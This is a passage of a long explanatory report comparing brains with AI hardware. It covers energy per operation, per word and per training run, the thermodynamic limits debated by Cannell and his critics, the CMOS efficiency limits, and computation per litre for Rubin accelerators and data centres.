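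AI hardware compares less well with the brain on sustained performance. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs 50 trillion operations per joule, about 160 times as many as the Grok 4 run. Epoch AI finds that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year, and at that rate a 160-fold gap would take about 15 years to close. If the brain instead performs 10¹³ FLOP/s, the gap nearly vanishes, and at 10¹⁷ it grows to about 16,000-fold. Even with that larger gap, New Carlisle, with a power draw equal to that of 52 million brains, would perform thousands of times as many operations per second as one brain.

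### Moving data takes more energy than arithmetic

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. An H100 has 50 megabytes of cache close to its arithmetic units and 80 gigabytes of slower memory next to the chip. A model with 10 billion 8-bit parameters fills 10 gigabytes, so nearly all of them have to travel from the slower memory again for every token:

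**reading the parameters: 10 GB ÷ 3,300 GB/s ≈ 3 milliseconds**

**arithmetic: 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) = 0.01 milliseconds**

If the chip serves only one user, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. At its full power of 700 watts, the chip uses 2.1 joules in the 3 milliseconds it takes to produce each token. Fetching a parameter also takes far more energy than calculating with it. At a typical 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, fetching an 8-bit parameter takes 32 picojoules, while the multiplication and addition together take about 0.7 picojoules at the chip's peak efficiency.

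Batching, which means processing many users' requests together, spreads this cost. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for every request in the batch. Olin-Ammentorp describes the effect with a simple formula:

**energy per token ≈ m + k ÷ b**

The energy used per token for each request is k/b + m, where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy needed to load the parameters, and m is the extra energy each request needs. If k is 2.1 joules and m is 0.05 joules, a single request uses 2.15 joules per token, compared with 0.26 joules per request in a batch of 10 and 0.07 in a batch of 100. Larger batches save little more energy and make each user wait longer for the next token.

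In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) measured GPU energy for 86 models whose parameters anyone can download. Serving one request at a time took 9.8 to 33 joules per token, on average 6.6 times as much as serving full batches. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) points out that published comparisons that fix the batch at one request, such as Hugging Face's AI Energy Score, therefore make language models look less efficient than they are in normal service.

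Long texts limit the savings. The chip keeps a record of the text so far for each request, and other requests can't share it. The record grows with each token, so the chip must read more data and has room for fewer requests. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) splits the energy of a request into a fixed part and a part for each output token. A longer answer spreads the fixed part over more tokens, but a longer context increases the energy used per token. Yang and Armour found that tokens late in a long output took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as early ones.

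For the same reason, shorter number formats save less energy than chips' peak ratings suggest. Going from 16 to 8 bits at least doubles a chip's peak FLOP/s, but in Yang and Armour's tests it cut energy use by only about a quarter, with no measurable loss in scores. Using only part of a model for each token saves more. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) reports that models designed this way use a third to a half of the energy per token of ordinary models with similar accuracy.

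A brain can efficiently follow a single train of thought and respond immediately, without batching, because each synapse stores its own strength where the signal arrives. However, it can't answer a hundred people at once, and it still uses a lot of energy to send spikes along axons.

### Chips modelled on the brain

Neuromorphic chips borrow some features of the brain. Intel's Loihi 2 communicates through spikes and saves energy when there is little activity, and the company SpiNNcloud connects many small processors that work without a common clock. Chiel and colleagues argue that sparse wiring is also important. In an artificial neural network where every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, doubling the neurons quadruples the connections, so energy use grows with the square of the number of neurons. They report that energy use in biological systems grows only in proportion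 to the number of neurons.

The measured results are promising but cover a narrow range of tasks. In 2023, IBM reported that its NorthPole chip, which keeps the whole network in memory beside its arithmetic units, recognised images with about 25 times the energy efficiency of a GPU made with comparable technology. That GPU was six years old, and NorthPole holds only 224 megabytes, so a 10-billion-parameter model in 8 bits would need about 45 chips. Intel says Hala Point, a machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, can exceed 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule on conventional neural networks. That is about twice Rubin's dense 8-bit peak, but it is the manufacturer's own figure for suitable workloads, and nobody has trained a leading language model on such hardware.

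### Energy per word

Counting operations doesn't show how much useful work a system does. Olin-Ammentorp therefore compares the energy behind each word. People speak at about 200 words per minute, or 3.3 per second, so a speaker's brain uses

**20 W ÷ 3.3 words/s ≈ 6 joules per word**

A speaker's brain uses about 12 joules per word at a slow 100 words per minute and 4 joules per word at a fast 300. The whole body, at 100 watts, uses 30 joules per word at the usual speed of 200 words per minute.

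For the machines, Olin-Ammentorp took published measurements of 12 language models on NVIDIA hardware and assumed two tokens per word. The models used clearly less than 6 joules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar claim in February 2026, telling Forbes India that models are already efficient per token compared with human thought (*AI is already far more energy efficient than humans at inference*, 2026).

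Many models use less energy per word than the brain when run in full batches, but not all do. In Yang and Armour's tests, one model with 235 billion parameters used roughly 3 joules of GPU energy per token, or 6 per word, which equals the brain's figure. They also cite Google measurements in which the whole service used 1.7 times as much energy as the active accelerators. At that ratio, this model would use about 10 joules per word. A model serving one person at a time would need 20 to 66 joules per word for the GPU alone.

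A speaker's brain also processes sights and sounds and keeps the body upright. Olin-Ammentorp counts the energy used for these tasks because a person can't switch them off, so only part of the 6 joules goes into choosing words.

The larger omission is the energy used for thinking before answering. Reasoning models write long drafts, which the user may never read, before they give a short answer. Yang and Armour found that turning on reasoning in otherwise identical models increased energy use 3.7-fold on average. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning at 0.5 joules each and then gives a 100-word answer, the reasoning adds 50 joules to each word of the answer. People also think before they write, and someone who takes ten minutes to produce an answer of the same length uses 120 joules of brain energy per word.

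Comparing whole tasks is therefore fairer. Yang and Armour's benchmarks include the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which gives strong high-school students three hours for 15 problems. Models that scored above 80% used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours of GPU energy per correct answer. A student's brain uses 60 watt-hours in three hours, which is 4 per correct answer if all 15 are right and 12 if only five are. The most efficient models therefore use less energy per correct answer than a student's brain, and the least efficient use several times more. Energy use often differs more between models than between a model and a student. One model used 27 times as much energy as another that scored slightly higher.

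Everyday questions take less energy. Epoch AI estimates that a typical ChatGPT query uses 0.3 watt-hours. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) quotes 0.34 watt-hours from Altman and 0.24 watt-hours from Google for its median Gemini text prompt. A 20-watt brain uses 0.3 watt-hours in 54 seconds, about as long as it takes to say 180 words.

### Energy to train a model or raise a person

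Brains have a much clearer advantage in learning. A human body uses about 100 watts, so 25 years of life take

**100 W × 25 years × 8,766 hours/year ≈ 22 megawatt-hours**

A cluster that draws 100 megawatts for 90 days uses 216 gigawatt-hours, about 10,000 times as much. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is higher still, at 310 gigawatt-hours. It comes from four numbers in addition to the 246 million H100-hours:

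**246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 GWh**

The 0.7 kilowatts is an H100's maximum power. The factor of 2.03 accounts for the other hardware, 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and 0.75 for a cluster drawing about three quarters of its peak power during training. Epoch AI inferred the GPU-hours from xAI's vague public statements, so the total could be far from the true figure. On this estimate, the run used as much energy as 14,000 people need to reach the age of 25. The same energy would run the brains alone of about 70,000 people for those 25 years. For the older GPT-4, NDTV Profit's *AI Hidden Load* quotes 50 gigawatt-hours from a Stanford review, enough for about 2,300 people to reach 25.

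Training a large language model takes more energy than a person uses while learning, mostly because the model is trained on much more text. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens with 30.8 million H100-hours. At full power, that is about 5 joules of GPU energy per token. A person who hears and reads 10 million words a year takes in 250 million by age 25, and their body uses about 320 joules per word over that time. The model therefore used less energy per word but was trained on tens of thousands of times as many words. A person also learns from sight, touch and practice, which the word count leaves out.

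Learning, like other mental activity, barely adds to the brain's energy use. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that the brain's background activity at rest does useful work. Olin-Ammentorp points out that the brain changes only the regions involved in an experience. Standard AI training instead repeatedly calculates a correction for every parameter in the model.

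### What belongs on each side

Altman objects to comparing the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. "But it also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said on 20 February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *‘Humans use lot of energy too’* (2026). He included 20 years of food and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived.

A comparison of the energy used to train a model and a person should include the person's upbringing, but 20 years at 100 watts, the power the body gets from food, adds up to only 17.5 megawatt-hours. The Grok 4 training run used roughly 10,000 times as much. A person in a rich country also needs energy for heating, transport, schools and farms. By the figures Epoch AI uses, the average American accounts for about 81 megawatt-hours a year from all sources, or 2 gigawatt-hours in 25 years. Counting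 all of that energy, the Grok 4 run equals about 150 American upbringings instead of 14,000. This probably makes the training run look too efficient, since most of the energy a person uses has little to do with learning, and the calculation leaves out the energy used to build the chips and the data centre.

Including evolution would greatly increase the human energy total. If 100 billion people lived for an average of 30 years at 100 watts, they used about 2.6 billion gigawatt-hours, or more than 8 million times the energy of the Grok 4 training run. But language models also benefit from evolution and culture, because they learn from text that evolved people wrote. Altman's examples include how people learned to do science, which models also get from that text. Counting evolution and culture for the person but not for the model makes the model look far more efficient than it is.

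Developers also use a lot of energy on runs that never become a product. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of research and development computing at each of three AI companies, OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same held for xAI, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,200 gigawatt-hours, or over 56,000 times the food energy of one person's upbringing. Some of the other runs also help with later models, so attributing all of their energy to one model would overstate the energy used to develop it.

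The machine's biggest advantage in this comparison is that a trained model can be copied. A company can run as many copies as its hardware allows without training the model again, while every new person has to grow up and go to school. Ostrovsky puts ChatGPT's audience at roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. If a model with Grok 4's training energy served that many people, its training would have used 310 watt-hours per user, about as much as a thousand ordinary queries. However, companies replace their models every year or so, while a person can keep working and learning for 40 years after the age of 25.

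## How close brains and chips are to the physical limits on energy use

By the usual estimates, a brain and a modern accelerator both use millions of times more energy per operation than the physical minimum for erasing one bit. That leaves enormous room for improvement in principle, but noise, switches and wires may keep engineers from achieving most of it. People who accept the same physics disagree widely about how much improvement is achievable.

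### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A bit is anything with two distinguishable states, such as a particle in the left or right half of a box. Erasing it means putting the particle in a fixed place, say the left half, wherever it was before. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this must release heat:

1. Before the erasure, the particle could be on either side. Afterwards it can only be on the left, so the bit has half as many possible states.
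2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the bit and its surroundings together can't end up with fewer possible microscopic arrangements than they started with. The surroundings therefore need at least twice as many as before.
3. Entropy is k × ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Doubling W raises the entropy of the surroundings by k ln 2.
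4. Raising the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by that amount takes at least T times as much heat:

**heat per erased bit ≥ k × T × ln 2**

At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Antoine Bérut and his colleagues tested the limit in 2012 by storing one bit as the position of a microscopic glass bead, which a laser held in one of two places. The more slowly they erased the bit, the closer the average heat released came to the limit.

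### How many erasures a brain could pay for

A 20-watt brain at the Landauer limit could erase

**20 W ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹ J) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second**

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) gives a limit of 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits erased per joule at 300 kelvins, which leads to the same number. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, Carlsmith's central estimate, each operation uses enough energy to erase about 7 million bits. Across his full range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, the figure falls from 700 million bits to 70,000.

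A single operation can erase more than one bit, however. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers with 16 AND gates and 12 small adders, about 300 transistors. An AND gate turns two bits into one, so it loses information, as do the adders. About 30 of the transistors switch in a typical multiplication, and control circuits can raise that to 3,000. If an operation in the brain needed 30 to 3,000 erasures, the brain's energy use would be roughly 2,000 to 200,000 times the limit instead of 7 million times. A synapse may well do more than a multiplication, since it also stores and adjusts its own strength.

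Much of the remaining gap comes from how neurons send signals. Splitting one molecule of ATP in a cell releases about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, enough for nearly 30 erasures. With the corrected figure for sodium, one spike in a rodent neuron uses about 120 million ATP molecules. That is enough energy for more than 3 billion erasures, but the spike carries a few bits at most.

For this reason, physicists whom Carlsmith consulted doubted that one can learn much from the limit about how the brain works. David Wolpert expects estimates of the brain's computation based on the limit to be far too high, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel notes that the nerves that signal a leg to kick use vastly more energy than the message requires. Jared Kaplan, speaking to Open Philanthropy, compared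 such a bound to capping the number of fraudulent votes in a US election at the population of the world. He still found the bound useful for countering the view that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes.

The preprint *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* puts the brain close to the physical limit, with an efficiency of up to 79%, by assuming that it performs 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. But Howarth and colleagues estimate that housekeeping and resting potentials use 40% of the energy in rodent cortex, which leaves at most 60% for all signaling.

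### Cannell's argument for an efficient brain

In 2021, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put the brain about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit, in line with the calculation above. In *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Cannell (2022) instead compares the brain's energy use with the minimum for a brain-like machine built as a conventional, irreversible computer. Such a computer loses a bit's energy as heat whenever it changes the bit. Cannell puts the brain within about one order of magnitude of the minimum for such a machine.

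His argument starts with reliability. Thermal motion can flip a stored bit unless an energy barrier protects it, and the chance of an error falls steeply with the height E of the barrier:

**chance of error ≈ e^(−E ÷ kT)**

At 0.02 electronvolts, near the Landauer limit, a switch is wrong 49% of the time (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). Cannell gives an error rate of 1% at 0.1 electronvolts, and the calculated rate at 1 electronvolt is less than one error in 10¹⁶. A conventional computer that needs such reliability therefore uses about 50 times the Landauer limit on each bit.

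To estimate the energy needed to send a bit along a wire, Cannell divides the wire into "tiles" about one nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron with an energy of 1 electronvolt. Passing the bit from each tile to the next uses the full bit energy again. A reliable signal therefore needs about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per bit per millimetre, or 10 femtojoules at a tenth of the voltage with error correction. Real wires on chips use similar amounts, which Cannell takes as strong support for the model. He assumes that the brain's fibres carry 10 bits per second on average, and his figures imply about a million kilometres of them. Their signals would need about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if they were less reliable.

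Synapses are the last part. Cannell treats each synaptic event as an analogue multiplication, in which the number of charged particles that flow represents the result. That number fluctuates at random by about its square root, so telling 256 levels apart, or 8 bits, takes

**256² ≈ 65,000 particles**

Cannell rounds this to 100,000 per synaptic event. At 0.1 electronvolts each and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ events per second, the synapses need another 0.1 to 1 watt.

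Wires and synapses together need at least 0.2 to 2 watts. A 16-watt brain uses 8 to 80 times that minimum, so "one order of magnitude" fits only the low end of Cannell's own range. The choice of 8 bits matters even more. At 4.7 bits, the estimate for a synapse that Olin-Ammentorp cites, about 700 particles are enough, which cuts the minimum energy for synapses by a factor of 100. Cannell argues that learning needs 5 to 8 bits and that a minority of very precise synapses accounts for most of the total. That could be right, but the result then depends on a quantity that neuroscientists have barely measured.

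A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023) doubted that synapses are close to any physical limit, because a synapse releases about 10,000 signalling molecules for each spike and then has to pump them back. Cannell answered that this event amounts to reading a stored number, multiplying by it and updating it, which takes many particles in any analogue device. The commenter replied that this still didn't explain a 10,000-fold redundancy.

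### Recoverable energy and digital multiplication

DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputed all three parts of the argument. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but the machine doesn't have to lose the stored energy, just as a compressed spring can give back most of the energy it holds. Thermodynamics requires the loss of only kT ln 2, however reliable the bit is.

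Computers also don't have to multiply with analogue signals. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so erasing both takes at least 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue synapse. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy.

This physics is correct, but nobody knows how to build a multiplier that uses only 0.32 electronvolts. A conventional multiplier also loses energy at every gate. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 4-bit multiplication with future transistors would take between 6 and 19,000 electronvolts for the switching alone. An 8-bit multiplication needs about four times as many transistors, so it would take 20 to 75,000 electronvolts. Cannell's figure of 6,000 electronvolts lies within this range, so his analogue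 synapse may be about as energy-efficient as a conventional digital circuit.

### How much energy a wire needs

The physicist Steven Byrnes took on the wires. Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, describes a wire on a chip as a piece of metal that one transistor raises to a certain voltage and another transistor reads. Charging it takes energy proportional to the square of the voltage. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal on the wire itself would stand out clearly from thermal noise at about 0.7 millivolts:

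**(500 mV ÷ 0.7 mV)² ≈ 500,000**

Chip wires use nearly a million times more energy than they would need on their own, because the transistors at their ends require a higher voltage. When Byrnes puts 500 millivolts into the standard formula for a wire's energy use, he gets about the same result as Cannell gets from his tile model. The tile model's agreement with real chips is therefore no evidence for it.

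Byrnes also rejects the idea that each nanometre of wire holds its own bit. If the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage of the whole wire rises with it, so its parts never hold different values and no bit is overwritten. Overwriting one bit with a copy of another would release heat, because the pair could be 00, 01, 10 or 11 before and can only be 00 or 11 afterwards. A commenter under Byrnes's post traced the tiles to papers on the densest possible chips, where they approximate the energy needed to pass one switch's output to several others nearby. Those papers use the ordinary voltage formula for long wires.

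A forum user called spxtr supplied a counterexample, which Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, reproduces. It uses a real coaxial cable, 100 metres long, that carries a 1-watt signal at 5 gigahertz. Less than a tenth of a watt arrives at the far end, and the other 0.9 watts heat the cable. The most data that such a signal can carry follows from a standard result in information theory:

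**bits per second = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal ÷ noise)**

The bandwidth is 5 billion hertz, the signal that arrives is about 0.09 watts, and thermal noise at 100 °C is 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ watts. This gives about 160 billion bits per second, and so

**0.9 W ÷ (1.6 × 10¹¹ bits/s) ÷ 100,000 mm ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre**

That figure is more than 150 times below Cannell's 10 femtojoules, but it assumes a perfect receiver, and real equipment uses much more energy. A comment on *Brain Efficiency* gives 2 to 5 watts at each end for a 100-metre, 10-gigabit Ethernet link, which works out to 2 to 10 femtojoules, depending on whether the data in both directions is counted. The coaxial cable is also more than two centimetres thick. The example therefore disproves a universal minimum for wires, but a chip has room for billions of wires only if they are extremely thin.

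### Cannell's answer and the prize

Cannell replied that he had always meant only conventional computers, and that his original post named optical and superconducting links as exceptions. When a critic said that his phrase "thermodynamic efficiency limits" implied a much stronger claim, he called the criticism fair. He also wrote in a comment under Byrnes's post that he regretted using the word "fundamental" for wires.

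He then restated his claim as a trade-off between size, speed and energy. Thick cables use less energy per bit, but they take up space that a brain or chip needs for other things. By his figures, the thinnest axons use about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre and insulated ones about a twentieth of that, similar to copper wires. He thinks evolution and engineers are unlikely to have arrived at the same values by chance. But axons and chips both send signals at voltages well above the noise in the wire, because of their ion channels and transistors respectively. The similar energy use may therefore be due to these switches rather than the wires.

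Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who organised the prize, was so impressed by Cannell's post that he gave a talk on it. After more than a hundred comments, he wrote that he had become "much more skeptical" and that the tile model was probably invalid. Erdil, Byrnes, spxtr and DaemonicSigil each received $150, partly from Cannell. Gietelink Oldenziel describes himself as a layman in these fields and awarded the money for new technical arguments, whether or not they were correct, so the result is weak evidence on the physics. The arguments of Byrnes and spxtr are much better evidence because readers can check them against a textbook.

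### How much better conventional chips can get

Ege Erdil, one of the winners, also co-wrote the most careful estimate of where ordinary chips will stop improving. Nearly all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) technology, in which pairs of transistors connect each wire to a high or a low voltage. Ho and colleagues add up the energy of the switches and the wires in one 4-bit operation:

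**energy per operation = N × (Q + C × L × V²)**

N is the number of transistors that switch, Q is the energy lost in each, C is the wire's capacitance per unit length, L is the length of wire per switch, and V is the voltage. They gave each quantity a range for the best chips future engineers could build.

| Quantity | Most favourable value | Least favourable value |
|---|---|---|
| Switches per operation (N) | 30 | 3,000 |
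| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Capacitance of wire (C) | 0.2 pF/cm | 2 pF/cm |
| Wire per switch (L) | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

Near the middle of these ranges, a switch and its wire use about the same energy. Leakage through switched-off transistors was negligible. Thousands of random combinations gave a typical limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction. Assuming that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, Ho and colleagues conclude that chips can become about 207 times as efficient as NVIDIA's H100. Cannell had estimated that 2021 GPUs were one to two orders of magnitude from their limit, so the two sides roughly agree on this point.

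A chip at the CMOS limit would perform about 90 times as many operations per joule as the brain, if the brain uses 20 watts and performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the brain performs 10¹⁷, the two would be roughly equally efficient, so the uncertainty about the brain matters more to this comparison than the uncertainty about chips.

The limit probably makes future computers look too efficient, because it leaves out the energy used to fetch data from memory. An operation at the limit would take 0.2 femtojoules, while fetching one 4-bit number from a GPU's main memory takes about 16,000 femtojoules at today's 4 picojoules per bit. Unless memory becomes more efficient too, a chip would have to use each number tens of thousands of times before the arithmetic took as much energy as the fetching. Chips that keep memory and arithmetic in the same place, as synapses do, would avoid much of this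 energy use, but Ho and colleagues exclude them, along with analogue and reversible chips, from their definition of CMOS processors.

### Progress since the H100

Since the H100 came out in 2022, most of the gain in energy efficiency has come from using fewer bits per number. The peak efficiency of the 2,300-watt Rubin is only about 1.2 times that of the 700-watt H100 in dense 16-bit arithmetic and about 2.7 times in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's trend of 40% per year would have produced a 3.8-fold gain over four years.

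Ho and colleagues estimate that Rubin's energy efficiency is still about 170 times below the limit in 16-bit arithmetic and about 310 times below it in 4-bit arithmetic. If efficiency improves by 40% per year, chips would reach the limit in 15 to 17 years. Developers can't keep cutting the bits per number for that long, since 4 bits is already close to the fewest a network can use without losing much accuracy.

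| Event | Energy | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ J | 1 |
| Multiplying two 8-bit numbers, minimum by DaemonicSigil | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 17 |
| 4-bit operation at the CMOS limit | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ J | 70,000 |
| 8-bit analogue multiplication, minimum by Cannell | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ J | 350,000 |
| Brain, at 10¹⁵ operations per second | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 7 million |
| 4-bit operation on Rubin at its peak | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 22 million |

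### Reversible and thermodynamic computing

A reversible computer avoids the Landauer limit by never erasing anything during a calculation. Its gates keep enough information to reconstruct their inputs, and its circuits return the energy of each bit to the power supply. This works only if the voltage changes gradually. A wire with resistance R and capacitance C that charges over a long time t loses about

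**(R × C ÷ t) × C × V²**

Charging a circuit over ten times as long loses a tenth as much energy, but the machine then runs at a tenth of the speed, so it needs ten times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time.

Reusing memory is another difficulty. Takahashi and Hayashi show that a computer can copy information into memory while releasing arbitrarily little heat, provided the memory is already blank. A machine that runs for years has to clear its memory and reuse it. It can erase the old contents, which releases at least as much heat as the Landauer limit, or run each calculation backwards after saving the answer, which takes more time. Cannell adds that conventional circuits remove small errors at every step by erasing them, while in a reversible machine the errors accumulate until the machine spends energy to correct them.

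Hardware results are still modest. In 2025, the start-up Vaire Computing reported that a test chip had recovered part of the energy used in simple circuits. This shows that energy recovery works on a chip, but those circuits are far simpler than a processor that trains AI models.

Thermodynamic computing uses thermal noise instead of suppressing it. The circuit fluctuates at random, and its designers arrange the connections so that the statistics of the fluctuations give the answer. In 2025, researchers at Normal Computing described a circuit board with eight coupled cells that drew random samples and inverted small matrices in this way. They projected an energy advantage over GPUs for much larger versions but didn't measure one. Also in 2025, the start-up Extropic claimed a 10,000-fold energy saving on a simple image task, based on simulation.

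Byrnes lists less radical ways to save energy in wires, such as tiny voltage converters in front of each transistor or mechanical switches that respond to a few millivolts. Laboratories have shown that some work in principle. He sees no physical obstacle but doubts that chipmakers will adopt them soon, because a new switch would also have to be fast, durable and cheap to make by the billion.

### Which of these limits are physics

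Only the Landauer limit follows from thermodynamics alone, and it applies to machines that erase and reuse their memory. Machines also need an energy barrier against thermal noise, but physics doesn't require them to lose the barrier's energy, and it sets no minimum energy for moving a bit along a wire.

Cannell's minimum and the CMOS limit are engineering estimates that assume future machines will still discard the energy of each bit and, for wires, still use voltages suited to ordinary transistors. Both assumptions have held for every mass-produced processor so far, so the estimates are a better guide to the next decade or two of hardware than the Landauer limit. A successful low-voltage switch or reversible chip would make them obsolete without breaking any law of physics.

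The brain can therefore be millions of times above the Landauer limit and still within a factor of 100 of what conventional hardware could achieve. The estimate of millions is fairly reliable if the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The factor of 100 also depends on how precise synapses are and how far engineers can lower the voltage of a wire.

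## Computation per litre in brains and AI hardware

A machine can use little energy per operation and still fill a warehouse. The amount it computes in each litre depends on two quantities:

**operations per second per litre = operations per joule × watts per litre**

A chip can do more computation per litre than a brain while doing less per joule, provided that a cooling system removes the extra heat. Pumps, pipes and cables take up space, so the comparison per litre depends on how much of this supporting equipment one includes in the volume.

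### From a piece of silicon to a building

The smallest volume one can sensibly count is that of the two processor dies in a Rubin accelerator. If both are as large as a lithography machine can print and have the standard thickness of 0.775 mm, they fill 1.33 millilitres, about a quarter of a teaspoon. At the accelerator's peak dense rate in 4-bit arithmetic, this gives

**35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 0.00133 L ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s per litre**

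Even within the chip, most of the volume does no computing. The transistors and their wires take up roughly a hundredth of the thickness, and the rest is plain silicon that supports them.

The package adds memory, a lid and the board that connects everything. It is plausibly 8 by 8 centimetres and 5 millimetres thick, which gives a volume of 32 millilitres.

Supermicro's *Brochure AI SuperCluster NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives the rack's outer dimensions as 600 by 1,068 by 2,236 millimetres, or 1,433 litres. Rubin racks follow the same basic design, so the calculation below uses this volume for them too. The 72 accelerator packages fill only 2.3 of those litres. Cold plates, power supplies, other processors, switches, cables and empty space take up the rest.

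NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin accelerators at 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in dense 4-bit arithmetic. If the site's buildings and cooling equipment cover 30,000 square metres and average 10 metres in height, they fill 300 million litres. The accelerator racks take up less than 0.3% of that volume, and the processor dies total 53 litres.

A 1.4 kg brain has a volume of about 1.35 litres, because its tissue is slightly denser than water. The table uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, with Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ in brackets. It assumes a 70-litre body that runs on 100 watts.

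| System | Volume | FLOP/s per litre | Watts per litre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, processor dies only | 1.33 mL | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 million |
| Rubin, package | 32 mL | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 72,000 |
| Rubin, rack | 1,433 L | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 158 |
| Rubin, 100-megawatt site | 300 million L | 4.7 × 10¹² | 0.3 |
| Brain | 1.35 L | 7 × 10¹⁴ (7 × 10¹² to 7 × 10¹⁶) | 12–15 |
| Brain and body | 70 L | 1.4 × 10¹³ (1.4 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹⁵) | 1.4 |

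The first two power densities assume 2,300 watts per accelerator. The first is somewhat too high, because the memory uses part of that power. The rack's power density is based on the 227 kilowatts of cooling per rack in Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. All the hardware computation figures are peak rates in 4-bit arithmetic. They halve in 8-bit arithmetic and fall to about a ninth in 16-bit arithmetic.

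### Silicon's lead ends at about the size of a rack

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the bare dies perform about 35,000 times as many operations per litre. They also produce more than 100,000 times as much heat per litre, so their advantage comes entirely from higher power density. At the brain's 15 watts per litre, the same silicon would perform about a third as many operations per litre as the brain.

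The package still delivers more computation per litre than the brain under every estimate in Carlsmith's range, even in 16-bit arithmetic. But a package needs a cold plate and a power supply to run, and the rack is the smallest unit that includes most of the equipment the chips need nearby. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the rack leads by a factor of 2.4 in 4-bit arithmetic, roughly ties in 8-bit and trails by a factor of almost four in 16-bit. Depending on the estimate for the brain, the 4-bit result ranges from a 240-fold lead for the rack to a 42-fold lead for the brain.

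Racks run below their peak in real workloads. At 40% of peak, the average that Pilz and colleagues assume for training runs, the rack would perform 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per litre, the same as the brain. Including the other racks in a hall also lowers the average. Gigabyte, a server maker, sells NVIDIA Vera Rubin systems in groups of eight compute racks and 12 management racks. If all 20 are the same size, the group's peak performance per litre is 40% of that of the compute racks alone, which is also the same as the brain's.

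It is fairer to compare a whole site with a brain and its body than with a brain alone, because the body pumps the brain's blood, removes its heat and processes its fuel. On the central estimate, the brain and body together perform three times as much computation per litre as the site. That difference is too small to establish which is higher, because the building's volume is a rough assumption and NVIDIA's figure for how many accelerators 100 megawatts can run may be optimistic. Supermicro plans for 1,152 accelerators on every 5 megawatts, or about 23,000 on 100 megawatts, which would cut the site's computation per litre by more than 40%.

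People also need buildings. The brain of an office worker with 30 cubic metres of space performs about 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per litre of office space, around 140 times less than the data centre's figure.

### Memory per litre

Olin-Ammentorp estimates the brain's memory by multiplying its 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 4.7 bits each, the information contained in the variation between synapses. The total is 59 to 590 terabytes. A Rubin accelerator has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so matching that total would take about 200 to 2,000 of them.

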